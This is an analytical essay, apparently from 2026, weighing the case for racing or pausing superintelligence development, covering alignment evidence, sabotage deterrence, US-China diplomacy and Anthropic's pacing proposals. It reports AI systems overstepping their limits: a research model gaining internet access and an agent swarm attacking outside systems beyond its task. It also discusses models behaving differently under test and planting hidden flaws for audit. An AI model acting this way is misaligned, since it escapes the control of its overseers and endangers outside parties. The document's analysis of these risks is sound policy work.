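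Good behavior in today's models is also imperfect evidence that future models will be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Current models work mostly on tasks that people can check, and they could not hold on to power if they tried to seize it. A superintelligence would do work that no person understands and might be able to disobey successfully, a situation that no test on a weaker model reproduces.

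An unexplained failure today is still concerning, because a developer that cannot correct a model it can study has little reason to be confident about one it cannot understand. A fix is somewhat reassuring if the developer understands why it works and can predict where it will stop working. Without that understanding, a good score is weak evidence about how a more capable model will behave.

### What caution has cost so far

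OpenAI has paused work for safety reasons twice in recent months. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

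The second pause took 11 days, or about 12% of a three-month lead. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an 11-day delay leaves a company's models with time horizons about 7% shorter than they would otherwise have been. If they doubled every month, the same delay would leave them about 22% shorter. The actual setback was probably less than 11 days of progress, because staff and chips could do other work, as most of the freed chips did when OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August.

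Eight such pauses would nearly use up a three-month lead, and the six months Aschenbrenner would set aside for safety equal almost 17 of them. The September pause led to better containment, which is much easier to build than a solution to alignment. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a week or two without losing its position, but a company that had to wait for a research breakthrough would not know when it could start again.

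Routine checks could eventually delay AI development more than pauses do. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A one-week review would take up about 4% of the time between model generations if a new generation appeared every six months, and 39% if one appeared every 18 days. AI could speed up the review, but then the developer would be relying on AI to judge whether AI is safe.

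### Which results would favor each reading

A useful measure is how long developers take, after discovering a new kind of failure, to find a fix that holds in situations unlike those in training. Anthropic took about six months to fix the misbehavior in Claude 4, from the release of those models in May 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is roughly one generation at today's pace, but ten if a new generation appears every 18 days. If repair times fall as fast as the time between generations, alignment is keeping pace, and the first-mover reading's premise about control becomes more plausible. If repairs still take months when new generations arrive every few weeks, the suicide-race reading gains support.

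It would be very good news if automated researchers could find faults that nobody had told them to look for. Developers could test this by secretly training a flaw into a model more capable than the automated researchers. The researchers would then have to find the flaw, explain it and remove it, without a known answer to score their progress against. Success would extend the August results to the kind of problem they leave out. Failure on a planted flaw would be a bad sign for the researchers' ability to handle flaws that arise by accident.

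Before training their next model, developers could also write down how they expect it to misbehave. A record of accurate predictions across several large jumps in ability would be better evidence than any safety score, because it would show that developers understand how training generalizes. Repeated surprises would support the suicide-race reading even if each did little harm.

It would also be good news if models behaved well when their internal activity gave no sign that they suspected a test, and kept doing so after months of further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive such training. A lower rate of incidents would be harder to interpret. If companies have cut their models off from the internet, the models have fewer chances to attack anyone, and the rate would fall even if their behavior had not improved.

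## Predicting how rival states respond

A leading country that knew how to align its system would still have to finish building it, and a rival that feared the result might try to stop it. Holding back also depends on the rival, because a country that does so alone gains little if someone else builds the system anyway. Judging the case for racing or for holding back therefore requires predicting whether the rival will attack, race or join an agreement.

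### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would not let anyone finish building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the expected standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

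The argument is that a state behind in the race has reason to disable the leader's project. If the leader loses control of a superintelligence, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The trailing state therefore doesn't need to know whether the first-mover reading or the suicide-race reading is correct. AI projects are also fairly easy to disable. A government that understands all this will expect sabotage and won't try to build superintelligence alone, even without a treaty.

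Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage training data, model weights or chips, so that the finished model disappoints its makers. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps to hide the attack.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
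4. Missiles hit the data center or the power plant.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A developer could put its data center underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A buried site would be hard to cool and harder to expand, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on what a US government program would need, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

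States would still have to maintain deterrence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, make clear which actions would provoke which response, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

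### Would the threat work?

Deterrence by sabotage requires the follower to notice a dangerous project, recognize when it has gone too far, have a way to stop it, and convince the leader that it would act. Each is harder than it was with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is a distinct event that radar can detect. AI companies, however, are already using AI to speed up their research, and nobody has said how much speedup is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

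Critics disagree about how serious these problems are. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. RAND has published a commentary on the proposal and a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, draws on this debate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

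Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that once AI projects can resist hackers and saboteurs, rival states can only threaten missile strikes, which makes the standoff dangerously unstable. Companies are already moving toward this kind of security for other reasons. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet to contain its models, and this probably also makes it harder for foreign hackers to get in.

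Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. If an attack destroys a data center but a copy of the model survives elsewhere, the developer can start again on other chips. With the two countries' public models about three months apart, an attack that delays the leader by six months would put the attacker three months ahead. The victim would then have the same reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect both sides to foresee this and stop, but a government might see a chance to win.

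History offers some support for both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What a visible takeoff would change

A simple calculation shows why a report of rapid self-improvement might provoke an attack. Let q be the follower's estimate of the chance that the leader's project will end in domination or loss of control, H the harm this would do to the follower, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and W the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when

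s × q × H > W.

The table sets H at 100. The other figures are invented too.

| Type of attack | Cost (W) | Chance it works (s) | Worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Missile strike | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Missile strike after the leader has spread copies of its model | 20 | 20% | 100%, so never |

A follower that puts q at 5% leaves the project alone. If it learns that the leader's AI is rapidly improving itself and raises q to 60%, even a missile strike becomes worthwhile. But if the leader is about to copy its model to many sites, soon no such attack will be worthwhile, so the follower has to act while it is still unsure. Mowshowitz describes the same pressure in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, where a state facing a rival's superintelligence is unsure what is coming but knows it may soon be too late to act.

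The leader also has reasons to attack. It may want to disable the follower's hackers and missiles before they can interrupt its project, or to slow the follower down if it is catching up. But if the leader expects superintelligence within weeks, it might prefer to stay quiet and finish. The follower would then have much less time to respond, particularly if its intelligence service needs months to work out what the leader is doing.

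A narrow gap makes the follower less afraid of being dominated, since it may soon have an equally good system, but no less afraid that humans will lose control of AI. A government that sees the race as suicidal may therefore be more willing to attack than one that only fears coming second, although it also has the strongest reason to stop its own project.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

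Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. They describe several routes to war besides preventive attack. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI ability, so each side may overestimate its own strength and enter a crisis expecting to win. One side may not know that hackers have disabled some of its weapons. Faster warfare could also tempt a weaker state to let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to fire. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might have fought even without an AI race.

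Rendall and colleagues are less certain about preventive war. As long as superintelligence is only a theory, officials may dismiss it as science fiction and see no reason to fight over it. But states have risked nuclear war before to avoid a large shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take that risk if its rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Evidence that convinces governments to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make them both more careful and more willing to attack.

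On loss of control, they add that a race encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. They also describe the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several developers each judge whether a system is safe enough to build, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all five refrain is only 59%.

Conversely, if any developer solves alignment and publishes the method, all the others can use it. Rendall and colleagues, like Tegmark, think whoever finds such a method has reason to share it. They compare this to the US decision to tell the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, while those devices don't make nuclear weapons more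 destructive.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not find the level of secrecy and technology control that surrounded nuclear weapons programs. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They concede that China might start racing if it came to believe the story.

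Whether China is racing depends on what one means by both "China" and "racing". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and notes that AGI is just a business buzzword in such settings. A company's sales pitch, a scientist's research plan and a Politburo decision are very different kinds of evidence of racing.

The evidence that China wants AGI is strong. In an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) describes a system in which the state builds computing centers and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Before that, people could argue that the Chinese term for AGI meant only AI with many uses. *Wuhan's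 AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that state-funded institutes are also trying routes to AGI that do not rely on language models alone, such as giving AI a body.

Companies have begun to talk about self-improvement too. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, as Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

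There is less evidence that China wants superintelligence. The clearest evidence comes from Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this as a sign of what the state wants, but Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has commercial reasons to say it. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese scientists who favor self-improvement generally do not envision a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software.

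Investment in AI does not show whether a state is racing to superintelligence, because the same data center can run factory software, serve chatbots or train a model that designs its successor. The share of chips that a company gives to automated AI research would be a better indicator, but outsiders rarely know it. Yang Jianlei (2026), in an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, calls AI a tool of production and wants China to move from following to leading. China could try to lead in AI for its economy without seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

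#### What official publications say about the danger

In November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on an "intelligence explosion". As jacquesthibs summarizes it, the article warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "explosion" more loosely, as something like a burst of progress.

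Other Chinese writers set conditions on AI without opposing it. Fan Yaolin (2026), who works at a research center under the industry ministry, writes in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that he wants AGI that people can observe and restrain, and for which someone can be held responsible. He rejects the idea of building a powerful system first and adding guardrails later. According to the website Guangming Online (2026), Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed at a conference on November 20 that AI may improve itself but must not approve its own evolution.

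These warnings have not made Beijing more willing to slow down. Rao (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security wrote that AI posed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime, but that Beijing rejected American calls to slow development. The writer Fang Shimin (2026) says that China would never allow a debate about slowing down, and describes a Peking University vice-dean who is sure that China will overtake the United States within three to five years. Fang goes too far in suggesting that China does not discuss the danger, since *Qiushi* did, though that does not show that people there could argue for a pause.

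This evidence shows that China wants AGI, is starting to work on self-improving models and takes loss of control seriously. It does not show a state program to reach superintelligence before the United States, though such a program could be secret. Even if China wants only AGI, it may still go further. If AGI can do AI research, a company trying to build a better production tool may end up with a system that builds its own successors.

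The distinction still matters for negotiations. If Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy, it would give up much less by accepting a ban on superintelligence than by accepting a limit on AGI, and American negotiators would have a better chance of getting the ban.

### What an agreement could verify

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail. Armies want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But MAIM also works much better with inspections, because a state that cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one may attack the wrong target or miss the right one. Inspectors who could guide sabotage could also check compliance with a treaty, so the two proposals differ more over how to respond to a violation than over how to detect one.

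Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and satellites can see very large data centers. Software built into chips could report their location. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder.

| What inspectors want to know | How well they could check it |
|---|---|
| Where the largest data centers are | Well, from satellite images and power supplies |
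| How many advanced chips a country has | Fairly well for new chips, less well for smuggled chips and old stock |
| Whether a declared data center is training a large new model | Possibly, with access to the site and its records |
| Whether AI agents there are serving customers or doing AI research | Poorly, because both consist of running a finished model |
| Whether a team has found a much more efficient method | Hardly at all, since the method may fit in a short file |

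AI might help with the middle rows. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the operator was complying, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would require solving a small version of the alignment problem first.

Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough, and inspectors could easily miss them. If self-improvement doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the same drop would take two years. An agreement would last longer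 if it also restricted research on better algorithms, but inspectors would find that much harder to check.

Faster self-improvement also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Suppose a cheater needs 12 months to build a decisive system, inspectors need three months to be sure of their findings, and governments need another three to act. Governments would stop the project six months before it finished. If self-improvement cut the 12 months to three, they would act three months too late. An agreement is therefore easiest to enforce if countries reach it before takeoff, although they have the least proof then that they need one.

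### Where diplomacy stands

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. On September 26, their governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with its next session due in November, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Also on September 26, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down and should not combine its efforts with China's, "because we're leading by a lot". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to a hoax.

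Trump sounded more cooperative after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said on November 20 that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

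Neither government has announced a limit on training or self-improvement. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, even though it restricts nobody. If a training run collapses, its developer may not know whether a bug or a foreign attack caused it. If an American model breaks into a Chinese network during a poorly isolated test, Beijing may think the intrusion was deliberate. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if the other side believes it.

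Britain hopes to involve more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which the Prime Minister's Office outlined in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could help countries judge each other's progress, but the announced topics do not include a cap on computing power.

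Everyone can agree to "human control" because the phrase doesn't yet forbid anything in particular. Fang Binxing's rule is more specific, and negotiators could turn it into a requirement that people approve each new generation of AI before it starts work on the next. Inspectors could check that somebody had signed the approval but not that the person understood the system, and if generations came every 18 days, the signature would be weak evidence that they did.

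### Reading a rival's behavior

The case for racing would be stronger if intelligence agencies found a large secret Chinese program aimed at superintelligence, if Beijing refused inspections that applied equally to both countries, or if it sped up when American companies slowed down. In most of the race models, a country that expects its rival to accelerate regardless has little to gain from caution. But even then, the United States could win only if its project survived Chinese sabotage and the country kept control of the superintelligence it built.

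The case for restraint would be stronger if China accepted limits it could not easily cheat on, or delayed one of its models because of a safety problem. It would also be stronger if either country proved able to disable the other's leading project, because a state has less reason to start a race that its rival can stop. A reliable cyberattack would leave time to negotiate, but a threat to use missiles could turn a mistaken report of takeoff into a war.

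Some signs are ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. That month Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. A country might withhold its models to protect a lead, to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, or both. American companies also withhold some of their models, and officials in Beijing have to guess why.

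## How governments, companies and campaigners read the same evidence

Like officials in Beijing, other readers of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development have to guess at motives. Much of it comes from companies that sell AI, and most people who comment on it want governments to take particular actions.

Political scientists use the word *securitization* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the idea in the 1990s. People who accept that their survival is at stake may tolerate secrecy, emergency powers or bans that they would otherwise reject. The term applies whether or not the threat is real, so it would cover a government's accurate warning about an approaching asteroid.

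In the first-mover reading, the threat is a rival state. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In the suicide-race reading, the threat is the technology itself. In *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 黄 (2026) recalls that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. The threat from a rival state seems to justify export controls and a crash program, while the threat from the technology seems to justify a worldwide prohibition with inspectors in data centers.

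Some people warn about both powerful AI and China developing it first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for describing AI-driven drone swarms and a global dictatorship, then citing the danger of China getting there first as a reason for his company to help the United States.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence mostly to American sources. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers and think tanks are especially likely to believe that the first country to reach AGI wins. In a 2018 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. In a coordination game, convincing Washington that Beijing is racing may also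 help to start the race.

### Anthropic's option to pause

In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported data on how much Claude speeds up the company's work and proposed that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and society could catch up. A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The terms would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. If such a system existed and the others stopped, Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to stop too.

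They did not want Anthropic to stop alone. They wrote that it could do so at once, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in February, when it dropped its central safety pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals.

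Many headlines said that Anthropic was urging a global pause. The campaign group ControlAI responded with *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which accuses the company of being deliberately vague to please both worried and enthusiastic audiences. When CNN asked Clark whether the industry should slow down, he answered in part, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI is right that Anthropic didn't propose a pause; it promised research and meetings. But one reader pointed out that Clark went on to talk about easing off the accelerator. Another argued that someone who expects AI to go well, given sensible precautions, would want the option of a pause without wanting one now. Anthropic could hold that view without deceiving anyone, because it would simply disagree with ControlAI about the danger.

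David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, attacked Anthropic from the other side. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* quotes him as telling the company, "you want the government to save us from... you". The charge of inconsistency has some merit, but a company can consistently keep building AI while asking for a rule that binds everybody if stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals is a separate question, and the February change makes it harder for the company to prove that it is.

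In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus calls Anthropic's report to some degree a "bait and switch". He argues that it warns of AI escaping human control, while its data show only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. He still thinks the argument for slowing down deserves consideration. Outlook Business also quotes him as saying that Anthropic, with its public offering in mind, wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Readers can check his objection about the evidence against the report, but his claim about Anthropic's motives is much harder to check.

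The longest reply, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) from China's Fudan University, points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering three days before the report appeared and released two new models five days after. The same figures that make AI look dangerous also make Anthropic look like a good investment. Fudan's researchers add that the company is closely tied to American security agencies, and that the Pentagon agreed in May to put eight other firms' AI on its classified networks, where outsiders would find a pause even harder to verify.

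They also conclude that no state, including China, is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. If they are right, their conclusion supports the American argument that China will keep going whatever the United States does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* uses the same report to explain why the race can't slow down. Anthropic listed the conditions for a pause, and skeptics in both countries took the list as proof that a pause was unrealistic.

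The US government's most forceful response that month fitted the first-mover reading. On June 12, according to Fudan's researchers, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers. The order restricted who could use the models but didn't limit how fast American companies could build the next ones.

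### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September, Amodei was asking for more than an option. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

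He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such coordination.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments that both sides can verify.

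Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day. According to 黄, however, Amodei puts more weight on the United States extending its lead to gain room to slow down, while Altman wants common safety rules with China so that neither side risks losing control in a race.

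Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, in remarks to journalists at his Irish golf resort (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan holds only if a lead is decisive and the winner stays in control, and these are the two premises that most need evidence.

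Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country could win the AI race either by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded one Chinese family of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months. But the two ways of winning conflict, because a country that gives away its best models helps its rivals stay close, which makes it harder to reach superintelligence far ahead of them. Leavy makes a stronger case against a slowdown that China doesn't join, since each month of it would shorten the American lead by a month.

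In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to the people who would be in charge. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks the proposals all suit Anthropic and will change if they get in its way. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can punish a bank that misbehaves, but evaluators who depend on a company's permission have no such power. Karpf also expects evaluators to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn. His worry extends to the evidence on self-improvement, since METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on access that Anthropic granted and data that Anthropic later redacted.

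#### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly answers Karpf by proposing laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China.

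The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

If each generation of AI has to help build the next, a wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. The proposed law's 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, while the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule would allow up to 26. Only Anthropic's rule would permit a new generation every 18 days, the pace in the earlier example of a very fast takeoff.

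A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could erase much of their lead, because the public gap between American and Chinese models is about that long. The companies would lose less than the full 90 days, since their staff could keep working with older models. Anthropic's six-week training delay is nearly half as long as the gap, so it tests the company's willingness to slow down more seriously than the 14-day wait does.

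### What each party stands to gain

Everyone in this dispute has interests, and they don't all take the form of money.

| Party | What it could gain if others accept its view |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Investors' confidence, customers, and rules modeled on what they already do |
| Developers of open-weight models | Freedom from rules that assume a company can withdraw a model after release |
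| Armed forces and their contractors | Larger budgets and earlier access to new models |
| The Trump administration | Credit for American success and a free hand in dealing with companies |
| Chinese universities and companies | Weaker support for chip controls |
| Campaign groups | Donations, members and influence over legislation |
| Researchers and commentators | A reputation for having been right |

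The companies have the most money at stake. *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic's offering on November 19 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the speed limit and the training delay. At that valuation, 8% is more than $100 billion. So investors don't necessarily punish a company for slowing down, and a company can profit from a sincere promise of caution. Altman, by contrast, ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 because he thought it unwise during a run of safety problems, a decision that may have cost the company money.

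The Center for AI Safety also used the offering, publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and lobbies for regulation that serves itself. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) openly states that the center was acting ahead of the offering. Timing the statement to get attention doesn't make it false, and the same is true of Anthropic's June report.

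More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, for different reasons. Tegmark, Aguirre and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also notes the signatures of Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Some signers think Anthropic is moving too fast, while others probably fear that its proposed rules would slow everybody else. The list shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree racing is suicidal.

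### Why an interest does not refute an argument

If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but their interest no longer matters once the claim is confirmed. A roofer who says your roof leaks will profit from the repair, but you can look in the attic for water. Similarly, you don't have to trust Amodei to work out how a 60-day wait would affect the generation time, or trust Sacks to see that Anthropic is still building what it warns about.

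A source's interests matter more when outsiders can't check its claims, as with Anthropic's survey of its own researchers and the redacted parts of METR's assessment. A reader should give such claims less weight, especially when they help the speaker, and look for confirmation from someone with different interests. An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight.

Analysts can also too easily find a selfish motive for any position. In Fudan's article, one analyst wonders whether Anthropic wants to freeze the competition because it is ahead, or to slow its rivals so that it can develop further. The article treats Anthropic's military contracts as evidence that it belongs to the American security establishment. But it treats the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as branding, even though Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove them and said the resulting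 government ban would cost it billions of dollars. Either interpretation could be true. But if accepting military work and refusing the Pentagon's demand both count as evidence of self-interest, Anthropic could have done nothing to show otherwise.

### Two tests to apply before the next report

Readers can learn more by asking how a speaker's advice depends on the evidence, for example by checking whether the speaker said beforehand what would change their mind.

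Anthropic's old pledge passed this test unusually well, because it named a condition under which the company would not train a model. The company later dropped the pledge. Kaplan's reason was that competitors were pressing ahead, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. A condition means much less if the speaker can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient, although without a written pledge nobody could have pointed to the change. Amodei's November essay contains a weaker substitute. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe. A commitment to stop if embedded evaluators reported a particular failure would be much easier to hold the company to.

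The statement against Anthropic similarly doesn't say what the company would have to do to count as safe. Tegmark and Verdon would probably give opposite answers.

The other test is whether the opposite finding would have led to the same advice. Trump said in September that because the United States was leading by a lot, it should not slow down. Leavy, who agrees with him about winning, thinks China is ahead in open-weight models and also concludes that the United States should not slow down. If being ahead and being behind are both reasons to keep going, the advice doesn't depend on evidence about the lead.

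Soares would want a ban whether AI improved quickly or slowly, since he expects superintelligence to escape control either way. One way to test that premise is to ask him which result in alignment research would make him less worried.

Amodei's advice on slowing down has changed with the evidence, but his support for chip controls has not. He opposed a pause in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now wants to slow down because models have become capable and progress has accelerated, though he explained this change afterward rather than saying in advance what would prompt it. He has supported chip controls since at least 2024, through slower and faster progress, so a new report of acceleration can't be his main reason for them, though they may still be good policy.

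Marcus's distinction between faster coding and autonomous research makes his position testable, because AI could one day do the research without people directing it and prove him wrong. His argument is weaker when he takes Claude's progress as support for his long-held view that neural networks need help from conventional software, since he could have cited stalled progress as support too.

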